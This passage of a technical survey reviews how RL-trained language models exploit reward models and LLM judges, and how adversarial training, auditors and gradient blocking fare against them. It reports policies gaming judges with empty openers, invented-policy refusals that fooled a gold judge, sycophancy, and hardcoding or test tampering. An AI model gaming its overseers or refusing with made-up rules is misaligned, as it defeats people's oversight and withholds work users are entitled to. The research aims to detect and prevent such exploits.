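A judge that compares an answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no gives a reward of 1 or 0. This reward is flat except where the verdict flips, so its gradient is shattered. But the judge reaches its verdict by comparing two internal numbers, one for yes and one for no. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) defines the gap between them as F = z_no − z_yes, so a negative F means yes. An optimizer with the judge's weights can follow the slope of F instead of the reward. If F falls from 3.0 to 0.5,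 the reward is still 0, but the optimizer has covered most of the distance to a yes.

Rounded scores work the same way, and trainers often undo the rounding because it discards information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges that mark answers from 0 to 9. They replaced the mark with its expected value, s = Σ k·p(k), where p(k) is the probability the judge assigns to mark k. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives 7.4. If a slightly different answer shifts the split to 55% and 45%, the score rises to 7.45, although the most likely mark is still 7. This gives the policy more to learn from, including which small changes lead towards an exploit.

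A saturated score has a vanishing gradient. If an overseer passes its raw output through the sigmoid function σ to get a score between 0 and 1, the slope is 0.25 at a raw output of 0, but only about 0.0009 at 7, where the score is 0.999. A white-box optimizer can recover the slope by removing σ. Saturation may not affect training that uses only the scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method, scores several answers to the same prompt, then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers score 0.998 and 0.999, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

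Judges that sample their reasoning have gradients that are both shattered and stochastic. The reasoning consists of discrete words, and it differs each time the judge reads the same answer. Let e be the answer's internal representation and z the reasoning, drawn with probability J(z|e). The slope of the average score is then

∇_e E_z[ s(e, z) ] = E_z[ s(e, z) ∇_e log J(z|e) + ∇_e s(e, z) ].

This has the same two-term form as the gradient for an overseer that reads the policy's activations. A white-box optimizer can estimate both terms by sampling, but doing so requires many passes through the judge.

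A policy gradient doesn't need this formula, because it already averages over the judge's randomness, and in effect the same averaging defeated the randomized image defenses. If a judge gives an answer a 9 in 60% of readings and a 2 in the rest, training pushes the policy as it would for a constant score of 6.2, but with more noise.

Taking the minimum over steps also blocks gradients. If a process reward model scores three steps at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, raising the first or third score doesn't change the minimum. Only the second score has a gradient, until it passes 0.8 and the third becomes the lowest. A smooth substitute is easy to write down. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) weights each step's score r_i by exp(−r_i/T), divides by the sum of these weights, and adds up the results. At T = 0.1, the three scores above give 0.305, and every step contributes to the gradient.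 The paper introduced this formula to train policies, not to attack overseers.

### Why blocking the gradient removes no exploit

Two overseers can give every possible text the same score even if only one has a usable gradient. Policy-gradient training uses the score's value, not its gradient, so given the same samples, both overseers produce the same updates and the same final policy. They also have the same exploits, and training is equally likely to find them with either overseer.

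*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the reward favors the answer a model gives most often, such updates end in the collapse described earlier, where the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if it is wrong.

Experiments with yes/no judges support this. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the verdicts of the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose prompt included the reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept accepting.

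Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The same judge accepted 66.8% of them on average, and 90.9% for the worst combination of response and question set. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% on average and 53.6% at worst. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, so that it compared only the response and the reference answer, reduced false acceptances. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. The change improved the scores, but the verdict was non-differentiable both before and after it.

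*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a slower failure in a setup where an evaluator model answers questions about a solution and its answers become the reward. Accuracy rose and then leveled off. When the experimenters kept training long after that, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes" even when the solutions were wrong. Giving the evaluator the true answer for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, again by correcting scores.

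### Does it at least slow the search?

A defender could still argue that blocking the gradient delays exploitation, since an optimizer needs many more scorings without the gradient. A yes/no verdict should slow the search further, because near misses get no reward.

Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument for security. They write that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Their reasoning assumes a determined attacker, but a training run has a fixed budget and ends when the developers stop it. How long it takes to find an exploit therefore does matter to overseers, because an exploit that the policy would reach only after the run ends does no damage.

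A coarser score makes exploits harder to find by withholding partial credit, but good answers need partial credit too. Suppose an exploit has two parts, and the policy produces each independently in one of every thousand outputs. If the first part alone raises the score, training can make it common after a few thousand samples and then find the second. If only the combination raises the score, training has to wait for an output that contains both, which occurs about once in a million. The same arithmetic applies to a correct solution that takes two unusual steps. The coarser score therefore slows the search for both, and the exploit may well be simpler than the correct solution.

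Li and colleagues found that the outcome of training can depend heavily on the random seed. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems, using a yes/no judge with 30 billion parameters, and did ten runs with different seeds. In five of the runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000 outputs, which the researchers define as a collapse. On easier arithmetic problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both sets of problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

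A policy can miss even a very simple exploit for a whole run, and a small budget offers some protection. That protection is unreliable, since an identical setup failed half the time, and it also depended on the judge. With a specialized answer checker as the judge, all five runs collapsed, because the checker made up an answer when the policy's solution broke off before giving one. Training the first judge on strings known to fool it prevented every collapse. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but its three runs still contained 96, 164 and 191 wrongly accepted answers. None of these runs compared a yes/no verdict with a smooth score from the same judge, so they don't measure how much the blocked gradient contributed.

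Cheng and colleagues found that taking the minimum score over reasoning steps delays hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a process reward model. With the usual sum of step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and the average benchmark score fell from 39.5 to about 30 by training step 80. With a softened minimum, the average score rose to 49.3 at the best checkpoint, and hacking did not begin until training step 270. At 512 answers per training step, this delayed hacking from about 13,000 answers to 138,000.

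Both runs used only scores, so the gradient doesn't explain the result. When step scores are summed, a policy can increase its reward by adding steps that score well, and it learned to write introductory thoughts without solving the problem. Taking the minimum removes this exploit because extra steps don't raise the reward. Another exploit remained, and the policy ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless first step a high score even if no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Adding rewards based on the true answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3.

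A delay is useful if the trainers act before it ends. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on a mixture of an outcome reward and a judge's scores for individual steps. With a fixed mixture, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then reduced the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On one type of editing task, this beat the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone. They could choose when to reduce the weight because they had a trustworthy measure of the outcome and had already watched one run fail. Developers who rely on an overseer because they lack such a measure can't time the change this way.

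### Judges that reason before they score

Written reasoning might make a judge harder to exploit by making its scores more accurate, which would be a better reason than a blocked gradient. In the short-story experiments described earlier, reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test but mostly trained worse policies. Liu and colleagues ran a larger experiment, and its result looked much better at first.

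The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. Its scores were used to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before scoring and some of which scored immediately. These judges were then used to train three different policies for up to 1,200 steps. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

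With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that all of them used the same strategy. The model refused the request, citing a usage policy it had invented to forbid exactly what the user asked for. It then added an end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high marks, and continued to after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy.

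The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, this policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The other two base models didn't reach this level.

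The gold score rose because the policy had found an exploit that also worked on the gold judge, although a rising gold score would normally count as evidence that an overseer is resisting exploitation. The researchers could not have detected the exploit from scores alone and discovered it only by reading the outputs.

Several variations help separate the effect of reasoning from that of a blocked gradient. The successful judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without that stage, rewarding them only for matching the gold marks. These judges sampled their reasoning in the same way, so their gradients were equally blocked, but policies still hacked them as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Hacking was worse with judges that wrote about 43 tokens than with those that wrote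 about 200, and judges that wrote about 980 trained the policies with the highest average ratings of the three.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict the outcome. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, given grading criteria written by the gold judge, reached an agreement of 89.7 out of 100, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it in the usual way, while those trained against the reasoning judge received high scores from both it and the gold judge.

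Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning more directly, though without training a policy. They had judges reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the rate of false acceptances for empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9% on average. The rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on another. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the average rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

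Voting can raise or lower the error rate. If each verdict independently has a 30% chance of accepting a bad answer, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time. If that chance is 60%, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. Voting reduces the randomness in the judge's decisions and favors its most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. Since Zhao and colleagues changed reasoning and voting together, their results don't separate the two effects.

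### A process reward model that resisted gradients and failed in training

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests the same process reward models for mathematics with both gradient search and reinforcement learning. Skywork's models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score of the last step. Qwen's model, with 7 billion parameters, is designed to find the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score. The study has three tiers of increasing pressure.

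In the first tier, the researchers edited existing solutions and measured how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Rephrasing, reordering and changing the length had little effect, with average changes between −0.01 and −0.04. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45, while adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered them by 0.78 and 0.15. In their discussion, the researchers say that Skywork noticed when a solution was paired with an unrelated question and Qwen did not. But Skywork's average score fell by only 0.20, compared with 0.32 for Qwen, so it is unclear which was better at this.

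The second tier gave the optimizer white-box access. The researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, and searched for one sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of all eight. They used the relaxed tokens described in the previous section and gradually forced each mixture towards a single token. They put the tokens after the solution for Skywork, but between the question and the solution for Qwen, because tokens placed after the first mistake could not affect Qwen's score. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 contest. With 100 tokens, the average scores changed as follows.

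| Process reward model | Solutions used in the search | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model was highly vulnerable to attack. The larger one's score changed little, and the search against Qwen ended with a lower score than it started with. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen resists this optimization entirely, and suggest that taking the minimum is the reason.

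The third tier used scores alone. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 2024 problems, once against Skywork-1.5B and once against Qwen-7B. With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a model that looks for the first mistake gives it the maximum score. Zhao and colleagues' policy had produced nearly the same sentence against a yes/no judge.

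On this evidence, the overseer that looked safest under gradient search failed fastest in training. That matches Athalye and colleagues' second warning sign, an attack without gradients that beats a white-box one. Obfuscated gradients are one interpretation of Qwen's result, though Tiwari and colleagues don't propose it. Taking the minimum step score would be a plausible cause, since the search then gets a gradient only through the lowest-scoring step.

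A simpler explanation is that the two methods searched different sets of texts. The gradient search had to keep the flawed solution and could only insert tokens before it, so the score still depended on the solution's worst step. The policy could leave the solution out, which made the winning sentence available to it but not to the gradient search. The gradient search also ended in a broader region of raised scores than the one around random tokens, which suggests that Qwen's gradient carried at least some information. A fair test would let a gradient search write the whole answer, or make a policy keep the flawed solution and add to it. Under either explanation, the failed search was not evidence that Qwen would be safe to train against.

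Tiwari and colleagues also checked what the policy trained against Skywork had learned. They had another model rephrase its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematical content. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the researchers attribute to style. By comparison, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but the policy's accuracy was so low that this part can hardly reflect correct reasoning.

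The study used only eight solutions for the search and eight for the held-out test, and Qwen's starting scores on the two sets, 0.658 and 0.287, differ by more than the search ever changed its score. The researchers did not train a policy against Skywork-7B, so we don't know whether its partial resistance to gradients would carry over to training. The policy they did train was too weak for the contest problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero, so it had few correct solutions to reinforce and almost no true quality to lose.

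Cheng and colleagues' runs partly fill this last gap. Their policy was a capable mathematics model, and its accuracy rose by about ten points under a softened minimum before it, too, stopped solving problems. They also used a different process reward model, so the two studies together suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one reward model or one weak policy.

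## Training reward models on the outputs that fool them

Adversarial training is meant to remove an overseer's exploits, which blocking its gradient leaves in place. Developers search for outputs that the overseer scores too highly, add them to its training data with the correct labels, and train it again. This worked for Li and colleagues' yes/no judge, but they trained it on exploits that were already known. It is harder to show that this training also protects against exploits a policy will find later.

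### A worst case with no natural boundary

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on a fixed dataset. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of each example. For a reward model with weights φ, where an attacker may alter the rejected answer y_r, the problem is

min_φ E_(x, y_c, y_r) [ max_(y′ ∈ S(y_r)) −log σ( r_φ(x, y_c) − r_φ(x, y′) ) ].

S(y_r) is the set of permitted alterations. The inner maximization finds the alteration that the reward model scores highest, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this version ranks below the chosen answer. Trainers alternate between searching with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the altered answer fixed. An alteration the search misses never enters the loss, so the defense depends on the quality of the search.

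The inner problem has an exact solution if the score is linear. Let r = w·e, where e is the answer's numerical representation, and let the attacker move e by a distance of at most ε. The most damaging move is in the direction of w and raises the score by ε|w|. The loss becomes −log σ(m − ε|w|), where m is the original margin between the chosen and rejected answers. With m = 0.8 and ε|w| = 0.5, the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.55. Training can reduce this loss by widening the margin or by making the score less sensitive to all changes in e. Neural networks have no such formula, so the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted set.

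For images, the permitted set usually contains every picture within a small distance of the original. People can't see the difference, so the original label still applies. Text has no obvious equivalent. Inserting "not" can make a correct answer wrong, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the quality. Distances between token vectors don't solve the problem, because most points near a token's vector don't correspond to any token.

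A policy can replace its whole answer, so an overseer must account for every answer that is worse than the chosen one. Identifying these answers requires the true standard that the reward model was supposed to approximate. Every method of adversarial training for reward models therefore needs a substitute for that standard, and the substitute determines which exploits the method can fix.

### A second reward model as the substitute

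*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who proposed searching for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree but did not implement the search. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) listed adversarial training among the approaches that might make reward modeling work on complex tasks.

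The method that Bukharin and colleagues built, Adv-RM, replaces the annotators with a second reward model. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy, whose only purpose is to produce bad answers that the target reward model likes. Write r₁ for the target and r₂ for the second reward model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T(x) be the average score that r₁ gives to the starting policy's answers to prompt x. The adversarial policy's reward for an answer y is

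r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise,

where C is large enough that the second line always pays less. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 0.5 on r₁ and −2 on r₂ earns 20.5, while one that scores 2 and 0 earns only 2. The search therefore favors answers that the second model scores very low and the target still rates above average, even if the target would score other answers higher.

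The researchers then keep only the answers that r₁ scores above T(x) and for which r₁ − λr₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's answers. They use each one as the rejected answer in a new training pair, and the chosen answer is one from the starting policy that r₁ scores above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and attack the new model. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeds.

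Nobody labels the new pairs, so the method assumes that an answer is worse than an ordinary one if the second model scores it low enough. The filter is strict because Bukharin and colleagues found that only large disagreements between reward models indicate poor quality. They tested the design in a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. An attack counted as successful if the target scored an answer above average and the gold model placed it in the bottom few percent. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. Success fell to 73% without the filter, 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold T(x).

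They also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which answer, compared 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the annotators thought was worse.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
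| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. The adversarial policy found these weaknesses using only scores. Annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24% when it replaced them. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language-model judges may be fooled by the same answers as reward models, which is a reason to distrust experiments that use such a judge to represent true quality.

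The hardened reward models used to train policies were smaller, with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against them kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. In the simulation, the best gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the reward did not collapse afterwards. Accuracy on the benchmark barely changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%. The gain is therefore small for developers who already stop training at the right moment, and larger for those who can't tell when that moment has come.

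Ordinary training took 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, or 224 in total. Each adversarial round trains another policy and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours. Using more compute on the same attack would not necessarily help. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the pairs.

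Adv-RM cannot find errors that the two reward models share. Suppose both overrate a confident tone and give a confidently wrong answer a score of 2. With λ = 10, the adversarial policy's reward for that answer is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so training steers the policy away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The limit matters because reward models often learn from similar data, and a policy in ordinary training is rewarded in full for exploiting a shared error.

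### Which training protects against which attack

A simpler substitute for the true standard is a rule: random damage should not improve an answer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this rule to reward models and to two kinds of model used in search engines, retrievers and rerankers. When an edited answer y′ outscores the original y, training adds the penalty

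w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

If the original scores 0.4 and the damaged copy scores 0.9, the penalty is 0.25w. If the copy scores 0.3 instead, there is no penalty. This method doesn't need a second reward model or human labels, but it covers only exploits that someone can produce by damaging an existing text.

Tamber and colleagues studied four families of attack on reward models. Crude edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use white-box access to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score. Natural word swaps use replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, so the text stays more readable. The first three attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to the chosen answer and succeeds if the score rises.

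The editing attacks ran for up to 512 steps, and at each step the search scored 256 candidates and kept the best 16. The researchers attacked three rejected answers to each of 100 prompts, using reward models with 3 billion parameters. Each row below shows a different kind of training, and the numbers are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural word swaps | Sentence injection |
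|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD on token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| On injected sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

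Training on crude edits gave some protection against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the closest adaptation of the method used on images, helped much less. This may be because small changes to token vectors are a poor model of how text goes wrong, but the researchers also used only one gradient step per example, which is a weak search.

Protection transferred less reliably between edits and injections. In rerankers, training on crude edits slightly raised the success rate of sentence injection, from 21.1% to 23.0%, while training on injections cut it to 0.2%. Protection transferred better in reward models, where training on injections protected against crude edits better than PGD did.

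None of these defenses made natural word swaps much less successful, though the combined defense raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. Part of the 97% may not be error, because the test checks only whether the edited answer outscores the chosen one, and dozens of sensible word changes could turn a rejected answer into a better one. Tamber and colleagues similarly note that single swaps can be valid in context.

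The table shows results for medium-strength training. The strongest training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate to 42.0%, below the combined defense's 64.7%. It also cut the success rate of natural swaps to 89.7%, while average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

Increasing model size or training data does not reliably make reward models robust to adversarial attacks. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of a newer Skywork reward model, all trained on 26 million preference pairs with no known adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against 86.3% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% for the 3-billion and 88.0% for the 8-billion. Sentence injection succeeded more often as model size increased. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models hold up better under ordinary optimization, so the two kinds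 of robustness need not improve together.

How strong a defense looks depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. The clearest example is a retriever trained on crude edits. With 8 candidates for each of 8 texts over 128 steps, the attack succeeded 9.28% of the time, compared with 72.16% without that training. With 16 candidates for each of 16 texts over 512 steps, which means scoring 16 times as many texts, it succeeded 78.01% of the time, compared with 99.66%. Testing with only the smaller search would have suggested that the training removed most of the vulnerability.

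Reinforcement learning is a large search too. Tamber and colleagues' policy training settings imply that a single run scores roughly 330,000 answers, while one of their larger attacks uses at most 131,000 texts. The answers are spread over many prompts, but an exploit that works on one prompt often works on others.

The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty. A language model judge preferred the policies from the medium-strength hardened model in about 46% of comparisons and those from the ordinary model in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but modest. The hardened models' policies also drifted less from the starting model, which the researchers interpret as less reward hacking. The ordinary reward model had not failed badly in these runs, since its policies also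 beat the untrained model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the hardened models would prevent a collapse.

### Auditing the score and searching during decoding

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector, the Auditor. This small network reads the reward model's final internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. An adversarial policy, the Hacker, trains against both models. Its reward is r + λ log A, with a KL penalty, so it looks for answers that get both a high score from the reward model and a high A. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's outputs, including old ones so that it doesn't forget earlier exploits.

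Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the researchers need a way to choose which to label as exploits. They multiply two quantities. The first is the Hacker's score minus the chosen answer's score, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. The second is 1 − C, where C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's internal space, from the rejected answer to the chosen one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the chosen answer scores 1.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the Hacker's 2.0, the first quantity is (2.0 − 1.2)/(1.2 − 0.4) = 1. If C = 0.9, the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the chosen answer does, and the product is only 0.1. If C = 0.2, the product is 0.8, and the answer is a likely exploit.

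In the second stage, the policy trains on the gated reward r · A^γ. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one rated at 0.2 keeps 4%. This works only if the scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction would raise it. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so trainers have to choose one.

Beigi and colleagues compared their method with Adv-RM and with a control that retrains the reward model on the Hacker's outputs without an Auditor. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hardcoding outputs or tampering with tests.

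| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO, retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO, gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The control shows that the Hacker's outputs were somewhat better training data than Adv-RM's for reducing these behaviors, and that the Auditor added a larger improvement. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. A shared bias toward sycophancy is plausible, because people who label preference data may favor agreement. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the methods also differ in how they search.

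The researchers attribute the Auditor's advantage to its acting throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. Yet they freeze the Auditor before training the final policy, so that policy trains against another fixed score, r · A^γ, which may also be exploitable. They expect it to resist exploitation because the Hacker put it under greater pressure than ordinary training would. Testing this would require training a new Hacker against the finished combination.

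The Auditor generalizes to exploits that resemble those it trained on. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. When they trained it on sycophancy and tested it on excessive length, or the reverse, it scored 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test exploit was code gaming, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. The method also assumes that the preference data is right. If the chosen answers appeal to certain prejudices, an exploit that appeals to the same prejudices will look genuine to the Auditor.

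*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which searches for the reward model's errors during text generation instead of training an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning. It first trains a policy on preference data with the labels flipped, so that the policy tends to write bad answers. At each step of generation, REFORM takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one that raises the reward model's score most, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. REFORM also runs the search in reverse, steering a well-behaved policy towards good answers that the reward model scores too low. The other methods described here look mainly for bad answers with high scores, but undervalued good answers also distort training, since the policy learns to avoid them.

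This method uses an answer's origin as a substitute for the true standard, counting whatever the misaligned policy writes as bad. Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expect to influence the reward model most. They add the variants that reverse a pair's ranking to the dataset and train a new reward model on it. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and two safety datasets, this reduced the average damage from padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but not from capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, differences that a test of 512 pairs can't distinguish from chance. Policies trained against the new reward models were about as good as before or slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness, and note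 that a search through text can't generate every possible failure.

### Is robustness only a matter of sample efficiency?

Some alignment researchers doubt that reward models need adversarial robustness. They argue that developers can run RLHF with people continuing to compare the latest policy's outputs during training. If the policy finds an exploit, it appears in those outputs, people mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The policy then has to find something else that earns reward. On this view, the reward model only has to judge the current policy's outputs correctly until the next batch of human labels. Poor robustness makes training more expensive because developers need more labels, but it poses no special danger. Labeling also seems to have become more efficient as models have grown, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it further.

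Leike and colleagues offer some support for this position. They report that agents playing Atari games learned to exploit a frozen reward model, so the predicted score rose while the real game score plummeted. They recommend continued feedback because it lets people correct such loopholes as they appear. The argument also fits the definition of validity used here, though it assumes that people can recognize an exploit when they see one.

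Researchers at FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, accept much of this for ordinary RLHF. They agree that an exploitable reward model can be described as one that needs too many samples, and that the worst outcome may be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next without becoming useful, which is wasteful but probably not dangerous. But they argue that the difference in samples could be enormous. Suppose exploits are built from 20 stylistic features, each present or absent. If each correction teaches the reward model to ignore one feature wherever it occurs, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction covers only the exact combination observed, about a million are needed. The reward model then saves no labor, and developers might as well train the policy directly on human judgments.

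They also expect the demand for labels to grow. RLHF has mostly drawn out abilities that a language model already had, which takes little training. Teaching it something new takes many more steps, and people may not be able to label outputs fast enough to stay ahead of the exploits. In some domains, people can't judge the outputs without help from other models, so they can't correct the reward model on their own. A policy rewarded for bad behavior and later punished for it might also learn to hide the behavior instead of dropping it. As one remedy, they suggest returning the policy to its last checkpoint after every correction, so that it keeps nothing it learned from a faulty reward. The extra time this takes would measure how much the overseer's weakness slows training.

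The dispute is about how far each correction generalizes, and the experimental results are mixed. The Auditor's protection carried over from sycophancy to length but only weakly to code. Training on crude edits helped against gradient-guided swaps but not reliably against injected sentences. When Wolf and colleagues retrained repeatedly, the gains soon leveled off. None of these studies ran long enough to show whether patching would eventually eliminate every exploit.

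### Patching a Go program

The board game Go allows a cleaner test of repeated patching because the rules determine who won, so the test needs no substitute for the true standard. Go programs also play far better than any person, and an attacker can only choose among legal moves. If repeated patching can produce a robust system anywhere, it should do so in Go.

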